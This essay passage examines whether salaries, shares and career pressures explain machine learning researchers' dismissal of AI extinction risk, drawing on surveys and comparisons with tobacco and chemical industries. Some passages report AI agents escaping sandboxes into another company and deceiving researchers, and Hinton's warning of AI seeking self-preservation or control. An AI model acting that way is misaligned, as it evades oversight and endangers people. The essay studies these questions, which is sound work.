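# Career, commercial and disciplinary incentives behind machine learning researchers' dismissal of AI risk

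## What is to be explained, and what an incentive explanation claims

Nearly all of today's AI comes from machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. People who work in the field disagree about whether the technology could end in catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a lasting loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. In May 2023, many of the best-known scientists in AI signed a statement, quoted by Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others with equal credentials call the idea ridiculous, and many have never thought about it much.

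People who take catastrophic risk seriously often explain this resistance by what the resisters stand to lose. Many machine learning researchers draw salaries or hold shares whose value depends on AI development going ahead. They also need grants and publications, and talk of killer robots might embarrass their field. An account of this sort is an incentive explanation: it traces a view to what people gain or lose by holding or stating it. (People can hold a true belief for self-interested reasons, so motives alone cannot settle whether AI is dangerous.)

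### Two dismissals and a warning

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu. His best-known line on AI risk is "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", which Fortune (2016) reported from a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016. He first made the comparison a year earlier, in a narrower form, in an interview that survives in full as Splinter's *The case against killer robots* and that Robohub (2015) reposted on 27 February 2015. Ng said "I don't work on preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", which was that the work wasn't productive yet. He allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. So the 2015 remark is about how Ng chose to spend his time, and it depends on a forecast of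 how far off the trouble was.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply to the analogy, which points out that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas the field already pours resources into ever more capable AI. According to the reply, a fairer comparison would be a plan to ship humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. The forecast also looks dated. Part of Ng's evidence in 2015 was that translation programs still translated much worse than humans despite having read far more text than any human could. By 2023 Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, judged that the top systems had for the most part mastered language. He recounts in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries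 to between 5 and 20 years.

Ng, by contrast, became more dismissive. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science", according to Constantin (2026), *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. He had moved from saying it was too early to work on the risk to saying it almost certainly won't happen, and the second claim needs different support.

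Yann LeCun made a stronger claim from the start. On 13 June 2023, as chief AI scientist at Meta, he told a press event in Paris that the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) quotes those two words but paraphrases the idea they describe. LeCun had "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people. But he thought this was many years away, that such a machine would still sit in a data centre with an off switch, and that engineers who found a design unsafe would not build it. He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe.

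By October 2026 LeCun had left Meta and was running his own company, AMI Labs. The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, combines two of his answers. In the article, he says "zero concerns" in response to a recent string of incidents with rogue AI agents, and says he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The two answers are much the same in substance, but the distinction matters when quoting him.

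The warning comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun and Bengio. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic* in which Hinton said that even without a bad actor behind it, an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". A subgoal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts because it helps with its task. Hinton gave the example of a moderately intelligent agent that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and might conclude that removing people is the best way. He said a really smart agent would see that nobody meant that, but it might still protect its own survival or take control to get things done.

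Both men were referring to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. LeCun thinks the agents did what their operators had asked and that the "sandboxes", the sealed environments meant to contain them, leaked. Hinton stresses that the agents worked out how to collaborate and deceived the researchers about it. The two have the same training and the same prize, so their different readings may have a cause outside the evidence, or they may just disagree about the arguments, as scientists often do.

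### Belief, statement and attention

"Dismissal" can mean that a researcher privately believes the risk is negligible, says in public that it is, or has never seriously considered the question. One can easily occur without the others. For example, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might still tell a reporter it is nonsense. A researcher with the same estimate who keeps quiet isn't dismissing the risk, but outsiders can't distinguish that silence from the silence of a colleague who has never seriously considered it.

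The remarks by Ng and LeCun are public statements, so they are evidence of private belief only if the speakers mean what they say. Nothing suggests that these two don't. News reports can distort statements further, including warnings. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and Taylor's article repeated the word. Bengio says he never said that to anyone.

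Bengio also gives the best first-hand account of failing to consider the risk. He writes that for most of a career that began in 1986, he did not think about harmful uses of his research and paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. He then read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book arguing for concern. He understood the argument intellectually but carried on as before, "somehow looking the other way". In the same essay he says he accepted the usual reasons for setting the risk aside, above all that human-level AI was a long way off. He therefore had reasons for rejecting the concern and also failed to pay attention to it, and even in retrospect he does not clearly separate the two.

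Field's survey of 111 AI experts provides weak evidence that inattention is common. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it at all as only 21%, which is inconsistent with the paper's own breakdown.) Hinton was making a similar argument, and people who do not know an argument have not considered and rejected it. The respondents least familiar with the concepts were also the least worried. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but worried people may equally be more likely to read about them. Only one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme.

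Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy draw a different distinction, between denialists, who say there is no danger, and skeptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. This distinction is useful for judging arguments but less useful for studying incentives, because an employer's pressure on what people say in public may not change what they privately believe.

### Conflict of interest, and the step beyond it

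Yampolskiy (2021), in an earlier paper also titled *AI Risk Skepticism*, states the incentive explanation about as plainly as possible. He argues that researchers whose career, reputation, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He cites Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He also compares the industry to tobacco and oil companies, and says any ethics panel would flag the conflict of interest.

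He is surely right on the last point, but it proves less than it seems to. A person has a conflict of interest when others rely on their judgement and they stand to gain from one of the possible answers, which is a fact about their position. A judge who owns shares in the defendant's company has a conflict of interest even if she would have ruled impeccably, and she steps aside without anyone accusing her of anything. An outsider can establish the conflict from a contract and a share register, without knowing what she thinks.

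An incentive explanation is a causal claim that, without the interest, fewer researchers would believe catastrophic risk is negligible, fewer would say so, or more would have looked into it. Yampolskiy infers the cause from the conflict of interest without testing the inference on any researchers. His examples also involve different mechanisms. Sinclair's man really fails to understand, whereas the oil companies, according to Yampolskiy, rejected the public's concerns "despite knowing better". He also lists causes of skepticism that need no incentive, such as ignorance of the literature. He is more careful in the later paper with Ambartsoumean, where they write that they cannot "in good faith" comment on whether a skeptic's argument has an ulterior motive, although they promise in the introduction to reveal the critics' motivations "implicitly".

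The interest may be in one's self-image rather than in money. Bengio thinks people find it harder to give up seeing themselves as someone whose work does good. He writes that it is painful to face the thought of having contributed to something greatly destructive, and that people find comfort in reassuring arguments instead. A professor who owns no shares can feel this pain as strongly as an engineer with stock options.

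### Three routes from incentive to dismissal

Selection means that people who already hold a view enter, or stay in, the jobs where it is welcome. Few vegetarians apply to work at a steakhouse and fewer stay, so most of the staff will like beef even though the job changed nobody's mind. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe a version of this in science called "industrial selection". Scientists vary in outlook, and a company funds those whose outlook already suits it, without interfering in their work. The funding leads to publications, which lead to promotion, so the favoured outlook gains prestige even though every scientist involved is sincere.

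Incentives can select which questions a field studies as well as who works in it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) relays the concern that the industry's incentives influence which questions researchers consider worth pursuing and which answers lead to grants, awards and tenure. A researcher in such a field might never reject catastrophic risk because it never comes up in their work.

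Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. A couple who have fallen in love with a house get two surveys. They accept the cheerful one after a page, and then spend the evening finding faults in the one that mentions damp. They aren't lying to anyone, and they would pass a lie detector test. The AI equivalent would be a researcher who demands a rigorous proof of danger and is satisfied with an analogy for safety. (The same leniency could run in the other direction, in someone who wants to have seen the danger first.)

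Speech is filtered when people say something other than what they believe because they fear the consequences of saying what they think. For example, a waiter might recommend the fish because the manager is nearby, then text a friend not to order it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies generally require their scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and get approval before publishing.

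Suppose a researcher who has dismissed AI risk leaves a company that trains the most capable AI models, sells all their shares in it and takes a university post. If selection explained the dismissal, their views and public statements will stay the same. If motivated reasoning explained it, their private estimate of the risk should gradually rise, probably over months or years, as their wish to believe the risk is low fades. If filtered speech explained it, their private estimate will stay the same, but their public statements will change as soon as their contract with the company allows. An anonymous survey taken before the move would have detected only filtered speech.

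### Five tests

An incentive explanation makes predictions that outsiders can check:

1. People with the incentive hold the view more often than similar people without it. "Similar" matters here, since a company engineer and a university philosopher differ in much more than their employer.
2. Views move when incentives move, for instance after a change of job, a sale of shares or a new source of grants.
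3. Private and public views differ, and they differ in the direction that pays.
4. Statements against interest, meaning statements that cost the speaker money, standing or opportunities, are rare.
5. Documents such as contracts, review rules or internal emails show the pressure at work.

What a test should turn up depends on the route.

| Test | Selection | Motivated reasoning | Filtered speech |
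|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with similar people | A difference that predates the job | A difference that opens up after the job begins | A difference in public statements, little in anonymous answers |
| Change of incentive | Individuals keep their views; different people join and leave | Private views shift, probably slowly | Public statements shift quickly, private views don't |
| Private against public views | No gap | No gap | A gap in the direction that pays |
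| Statements against interest | Rare, because the people who would make them work elsewhere | Rare, because few insiders come to believe them | Rare in public, more common in private or after leaving |
| Documents | Hiring and funding criteria | Probably nothing | Contracts, publication reviews, warnings to staff |

The comparison test is the easiest to run, but its results are also the easiest to over-interpret. Bak-Coleman and colleagues collect examples from other industries. Studies funded by drug and device makers routinely report higher effectiveness, tobacco-funded scientists were less likely to link second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and reviewers funded by soda companies more often found no clear link between sugar and obesity. These differences are real, but they would appear whether companies chose scientists who were already sympathetic or their money biased scientists' judgement.

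Internal documents can be far more decisive evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that in the late 1970s ExxonMobil produced remarkably accurate predictions of global temperature rise and chose not to disclose them. Such records rule out honest ignorance. Failing to find such records proves little, however, because the company under suspicion usually holds the files, and motivated reasoning would leave hardly any trace in them.

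How much a statement against interest shows depends on how many researchers hold the view and what the speaker gives up by stating it. If few machine learning researchers anywhere believe in catastrophic risk, few will speak up about it, and the silence of the rest is no sign of pressure. People on the other side of the dispute have begun to question how much the speakers give up. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, told the newspaper *Libération* in October 2026 that young AI company employees who resign with a warning know they will attract attention and get to feel virtuous. They claim to be giving up money, he said, but they already have their stock options (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). Jordan explains concern by incentives, as Yampolskiy explains dismissal, and his explanation can be tested in the same way. If he is right, such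 a resignation is much weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks, but he gave no figures for what any of them kept or gave up.

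## How common dismissal of catastrophic risk is among machine learning researchers

Ng and LeCun are two people, and reporters quote them partly because they are blunt. Two research teams have put questions about AI's dangers to thousands of less famous researchers, and their headline results look hard to reconcile. In one survey, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction, or something about as permanent, at 5%. In the other, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. ("Existential risk", the usual term in these surveys, covers nearly the same ground as catastrophic risk.)

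### The typical answer is 5%

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, from autumn 2023. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, around 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part.

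Nearly all of them answered two questions that mentioned extinction. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of such machines, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question had three randomly assigned versions. The plainest asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. The other two versions, one limited to the next hundred years, had medians of 5% and 10%.

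The median estimate is 5%, so most respondents did not answer zero, and the average does not depend only on a few alarmists. According to the news site OODA Loop, almost 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to extinction or another extremely bad outcome. Between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5% in 2016, as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) records. Yet half of that year's respondents thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI able to improve AI sets off runaway progress, was unlikely to be broadly correct. Researchers can therefore reject one of the best-known arguments for concern and still think disaster possible. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that by 2022 the median respondent gave the same argument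 about even odds, and that 69% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

The fourth round, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. The full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* goes on "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that expected dates kept moving closer. They had already jumped in 2023, when the combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast of a year before. (AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which it wasn't, since the 2023 round was bigger.)

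### The greatest worry is usually something else

The second survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College London. The team listed 165,226 people who had posted AI-related papers to a large preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. In summer 2024 they emailed a random 99,516 of them and analysed 4,260 replies. About three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The list also included scientists from other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it, so "machine learning researchers" describes this sample more loosely than it does Grace's.

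The London team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3%. Another 4.0% fell under "alignment and control", and some of those answers may well concern a lasting loss of human control, which counts as catastrophic risk. Including all of them would bring the total to only about 7%.

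Among respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a survey of the British public that the team used for comparison, the figures were 57% and 28%.

All of this is consistent with a median of 5%. Suppose a medical imaging researcher expects AI to turn out well on the whole, but thinks there is a 5% chance that it ends in permanent disaster some decades from now. She also sees fake videos circulating before every election in her country. On Grace's survey, she would write 5%. On the London survey, she would write "misinformation" and tick the box for benefits outweighing risks, without having changed her mind.

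Grace's data suggest that many researchers are optimistic about superhuman AI but do not rule out catastrophe. In the 2023 survey, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. So about a third of the whole sample was optimistic on balance but put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or higher. More than half of respondents also thought that the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A question like London's could easily have drawn similar answers from this group.

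People don't usually decide what to worry about by multiplying probability by harm. They tend to worry more about things that are already happening and that their colleagues talk about. This is how the woman in the example can worry more about fake videos even if she really believes there is a 5% chance that everyone dies or loses control for good. One could call her inconsistent, and it does seem right that she should give that 5% chance priority over any number of fake videos.

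The London result therefore can't support the title of Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. It can't distinguish someone whose second-greatest worry is extinction from someone who finds the idea absurd. A few answers do show dismissal. One respondent, who worried about what people do with much less capable AI, wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". Another 5.1% named hype as their main worry, and one of them complained of people who see AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie".

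### The people who didn't answer

Most researchers invited to either survey did not respond. AI Impacts reports a response rate of 15% for its own 2023 survey and 4% for the London survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, report 7.6%. The London figures differ because they count different groups. Of those invited, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team kept the 4,260 complete responses with a ticked consent box (4.3%).

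Low response rates matter if the people who don't respond think differently from those who do. In the discussion under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter suggested that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Grace concedes that safety researchers tend to know about the survey and are keen to take part.

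AI Impacts took several steps to limit self-selection in its survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team sent many reminders and paid respondents, in many cases $50. About 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey, so few can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction. Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction, 5%, so the result doesn't depend on people with a strong interest in the subject. The team also found that women took part less often and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also took part less often, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction, so their lower participation lowers the overall estimate.

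These checks are better at ruling out an excess of worried respondents than at detecting dismissive researchers who never replied. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents seemed to have stayed away because of their opinions, and thinks the true share is lower. If the share is 10%, all of these people would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then the share of the field giving at least 5% falls from 58% to about 53%, and the median stays at 5%. If the dismissive group made up more than about 16% of non-respondents, the median would drop below 5%. The exact median is therefore fairly sensitive to non-response. The broader finding is less sensitive, since even if a third of non-respondents belonged to that group, some 42% of the field would still give 5% or more.

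The London survey is more exposed to this kind of error. The team sent two reminders but offered no payment, and AI Impacts notes that the team doesn't appear to report any attempt to measure how respondents differed from people who didn't reply. The direction of any bias is hard to guess. People with views on the social effects of AI might have been more willing to reply to a centre for responsible innovation, which could have lowered the ranking of existential risk.

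### Loaded questions and interested parties

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions for AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part. He objected that the way AI Impacts frames its questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat.

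He has a point about the question with five outcomes. It assumes that someone builds high-level machine intelligence, and its five boxes encourage people to put something in each. In 2016 the median answers, from best outcome to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%, which is roughly what one would expect from people with no strong view. But the plain extinction question has neither feature, and its median was also 5%. Grace adds that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before seeing any mention of extinction.

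A harder problem is interpreting an answer of 5%. AI Impacts acknowledges the concern that respondents who aren't used to thinking in probabilities may write 5% when they really think the chance is 0.01% or far less. Whole numbers come easily when the answer is a percentage, whereas Ng's figure of one in 10 million would have to be written as 0.00001%. If many people use 5% to mean "I suppose I can't rule it out", some respondents who appear concerned actually dismiss the risk. This is much less plausible for the large group who answered 10% or more.

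O'Donovan and colleagues object more generally that Grace's survey treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI experts are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. But a survey of who dismisses the risk only needs to record what researchers believe, however bad they are at prediction. O'Donovan and colleagues' criticism is stronger on priorities, because a researcher who fills in a probability of extinction has no chance to add that they hardly ever think about it.

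Critics also ask who is behind the AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan and colleagues note that the organisation focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's article discusses effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources and increasingly treats AI as a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. The suspicion is that AI Impacts might adjust its survey, perhaps subtly, to get results its funders like.

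Grace thinks it unlikely that AI Impacts slanted the survey to please funders. Money for such surveys has been easy to find, so the organization has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money raised for the survey also goes to respondents, and Grace says it would be weird to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to put the bias back in. This is a decent answer to the charge of deliberate slanting, but funders who already care about extinction may still readily pay for a survey that asks about it. The choice of question could then reflect their interests even if everyone involved was honest. That would mainly affect which numbers exist and get publicity, and wouldn't explain why thousands of researchers with no stake in AI Impacts wrote down 5% or more.

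The London team also has openly stated commitments. They describe their 3% figure as a corrective to the focus of "AI safety" on "long-term, speculative risks". They favour viewing AI as a "normal technology", and they urge policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their question suits that outlook, because asking people for their single greatest worry nearly always makes a distant danger rank lower. To their credit, they also report that their main hypothesis failed. They had expected researchers to differ markedly from the public, but the two groups largely agreed on the ranking of harms.

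### How much dismissal there is to explain

In 2023, about 42% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. This share is better read as an upper limit on outright dismissal than as an estimate of it, because it includes everyone who answered 1% or 3%, and a 1% chance of extinction is not negligible. Ng's estimate is 500,000 times lower than the median. The survey may miss some dismissive researchers who didn't reply and others who answered 5% but meant almost zero. But dismissers would be a majority of respondents only if nearly everyone who answered below 10% were counted as one, and on one version of the question even that wouldn't be enough. Outright dismissal therefore looks like the private view of a substantial minority. Neither survey measured how many researchers dismiss the risk in public.

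Opinion may have shifted since both teams collected their answers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), only 33% of AI practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, against 56% of the experts in a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025. The samples differ, so the gap may not be a trend, and people can be pessimistic about AI for reasons other than catastrophic risk, such as jobs or misinformation. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is more specific, warning of a "real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human understanding or control. It was signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of the companies that train the most capable models.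 The petition doesn't show how many of their colleagues declined to sign, but it does show that open concern is no longer rare inside these companies.

Researchers give catastrophic risk low priority far more often than they dismiss it. In at least 93% of the London answers, something other than existential risk or loss of control came first. Inattention is also common, though harder to measure. Only 10.3% of Grace's 2023 respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest, which fits the unfamiliarity with safety concepts that Field found. An incentive explanation that accounts only for people like Ng and LeCun therefore leaves out most of the field. A fuller account would also have to explain why so many researchers who put the chance of disaster at one in twenty give it so little attention. Part of the reason may be ordinary specialisation,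 since researchers can accept that a risk exists and still work on something else, as most cardiologists do with pandemics.

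## Whether working for a company changes a researcher's judgement of risk

People who attribute researchers' dismissal of AI risk to incentives usually mean a company salary, and the standard quotation for this view is Upton Sinclair's remark. Pay is also the easiest incentive to test at scale, because surveys of AI researchers usually ask where they work. If company money leads researchers to dismiss catastrophic risk, company employees should rate the risk lower than university researchers do.

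### How pay could change a belief

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which, the argument goes, keep their value only if the company keeps growing by building more capable models. A researcher who took catastrophic risk seriously would have to consider whether the company should slow down, which would lower the value of her shares. She would therefore prefer the risk to be negligible, and motivated reasoning could lead her to believe that it is. Her wish to think of her own work as harmless pushes her towards the same belief.

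AI companies can pay their staff very large sums. The *Wall Street Journal* reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a company valuation of $500 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few people get offers like that, and Altman was talking about a competitor.

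Most people who finish AI doctorates in the United States and Canada now take jobs in industry. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, 40.9% went into industry and 41.6% into academia in 2011. By 2022, 70.7% went into industry and 20.0% into academia.

The companies also depend on growth. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, a start-up founder, said the leading companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and that the key to doing so is managing investors' expectations and showing revenue growth.

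The argument that pay biases researchers' judgement is weak where it assumes that believing in the risk loses them money. One engineer's private opinion doesn't affect the share price. She can think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, keep her job and collect her shares on schedule. She puts that money at risk only if she speaks up, which could lose her the job or help bring about rules that slow the company down. Pay therefore gives her a stronger reason to keep quiet about the risk than to disbelieve in it.

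A researcher who thinks her work is dangerous can't hide that opinion from herself, so it can threaten her self-image. But she can ease that discomfort without denying the danger. She might decide that someone more careless would build the technology if she didn't, or that her own team is making it safer.

### Employer effects in other fields

Researchers studying several older technologies have measured affiliation bias, a difference in experts' risk judgements associated with who employs them. Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic found it among toxicologists in *Intuitive Toxicology* (1992). They surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and members of the public about the dangers of chemicals and how well animal studies predict harm to humans. Toxicologists in industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities or government did. Kraus and colleagues describe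 the gap between toxicologists and the public as large, but describe the gap between industry toxicologists and the others only as a difference.

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero found a far bigger effect in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). They collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Of the other 75, only 10 (13%) did. Barnes and Bero then allowed for each review's quality, topic and year, and for whether it had gone through peer review. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were still about 88 times higher for authors with industry ties. (The margin of error is wide, from about 16 to 476, because so few reviews broke the pattern.)

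In a 2011 article in *Food Policy*, Johan Diels and colleagues checked 94 studies of the health risks or nutritional value of genetically modified crops for conflicts of interest arising from funding or the authors' employers. Studies with an author from industry were much more likely to favour the product, and an association that strong would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Industry funding by itself made no detectable difference. This may suggest that employment matters more than a grant does, but the probability doesn't measure the size of the effect. A 2016 study by Thomas Guillemaud and colleagues gives a better idea of the size. It examined 672 articles on how well insect-resistant crops work and how long they stay effective, and found that results favourable to the companies were 50% more frequent when the authors had a conflict of interest.

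These figures for published studies don't show how a salary affects a scientist's private opinion. A tobacco company could pick sympathetic authors, pay for reviews of the questions with the weakest evidence, and leave unwelcome drafts unpublished. These choices would change what gets published even if no author changed their mind. A seed company mostly tests crops it hopes to sell, so its scientists may get good results partly because they study better candidates.

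An employer is much less able to influence a personal estimate given in an anonymous survey, because it doesn't choose the question or see the answer. Of the studies above, only the toxicology survey asked scientists for their own judgements in this way, so it is the fairest comparison for AI. It gives reason to expect a modest employer effect rather than one as large as in the tobacco reviews.

### What company and university researchers say about AI

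Three large surveys allow a comparison. They are the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the London survey and the Pew Research Center's survey of 1,013 experts in the United States, published in 2025. (AI Impacts' announcement of its 2024 round gives no breakdown by employer.)

| Question | Company | University | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (median) | 5% | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
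| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome (median) | 5% | 5% | Grace and colleagues |
| Chance of an "extremely good" outcome (median) | 12.75% | 10% | Grace and colleagues |
| Chance of an "on balance good" outcome (median) | 30% | 25% | Grace and colleagues |
| Names hype as greatest worry | 7% | 4% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Names jobs as greatest worry | 9% | 7% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
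| Names environmental harm as greatest worry | 0% | 2% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Has little or no confidence that US companies will develop AI responsibly | 39% | 60% | Pew Research Center |

The two groups gave the same answer on extinction, the question that matters most here. Responsible AI UK also reports that 3% of respondents to the London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry, and that this share was consistent between academia and industry. If working for an AI company affected researchers' private beliefs as strongly as tobacco money affected published reviews, the median estimate of extinction risk among company researchers would be close to zero.

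The medians could still miss a smaller effect, because many people answer in round numbers and a median can stay the same while the answers around it change. Suppose that 40% of university researchers and 49% of company researchers answered below 5%, and that a fifth of each group answered exactly 5%. Both medians would be 5%, although the company group would contain more people who might dismiss the risk. Grace's data show how this can happen. People who had studied in Asia and people who had studied in North America had the same 5% median for an extremely bad long-run outcome, but on the extinction question the median was 10% for the Asia group and 5% for the North America group.

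Company researchers were also less likely to take part. Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't, and found that people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference between the two groups. Perhaps company researchers were busier, or less interested in the $50 payment. But if those who didn't respond were mostly people who find the subject silly, the true industry median could be lower than 5%.

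The clearest difference in the AI Impacts data is that company researchers gave somewhat more weight to both kinds of good outcome. They gave no less weight to an extremely bad one, so the difference isn't dismissal of risk. It could reflect selection, since people who expect AI to do a great deal of good have more reason to join a company that builds it. It could also reflect mild motivated reasoning, since people can justify risky work by raising their estimate of its benefits. Surveying each person only once can't distinguish the two explanations.

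The London results look more like affiliation bias. Company researchers were more likely to say that the public is too worried about AI's risks. But the question was about risks in general, and a researcher could think people worry too much about chatbots and privacy while taking extinction seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues found no clear difference on several related questions. Similar proportions in each sector thought that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Company researchers were nearly as likely as academics (43% against 47%) to say that AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their work, a rule that would cost their employers a lot.

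It is tempting to read the extra worry about hype as dismissal, and it may partly be that. Researchers who didn't think human-level AI was inevitable named hype far more often than those who did (10% against 2%), and they named existential risk or alignment less often (1% against 5%). But hype helps companies to raise money and sell products. An employee who complains about it is hardly taking the company line, and may just have sat through more sales presentations than a professor has. The difference is also only three percentage points. (O'Donovan and colleagues print the same p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce a result, for several different comparisons. This looks like a copying error, so the percentages are the safer guide.)

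The largest gap in the table, 21 points, is on Pew's question about whether companies can be trusted. That question also bears most directly on the respondents' own employers, and people who work somewhere tend to think better of it than outsiders do, perhaps because they know more about its precautions or because they are loyal. This kind of trust could matter for catastrophic risk, since LeCun's argument that engineers would not build a design they had found unsafe depends on it. But the first row of the table does not show that company staff are much less worried about extinction, as it should if trust in companies had that effect.

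University researchers are also an imperfect comparison group because industry money may influence them too. Many professors consult for technology companies or hold shares in them, and most of their doctoral students will go on to work in industry. If company money influences the whole field, the gap between the sectors will understate its effect. The equal medians are therefore good evidence that joining a company makes no large difference to researchers' private beliefs, but weaker evidence that industry money has no large effect on them.

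### Three kinds of company researcher

Surveys usually put everyone who works for a business into one category. This combines people whose incentives differ a great deal.

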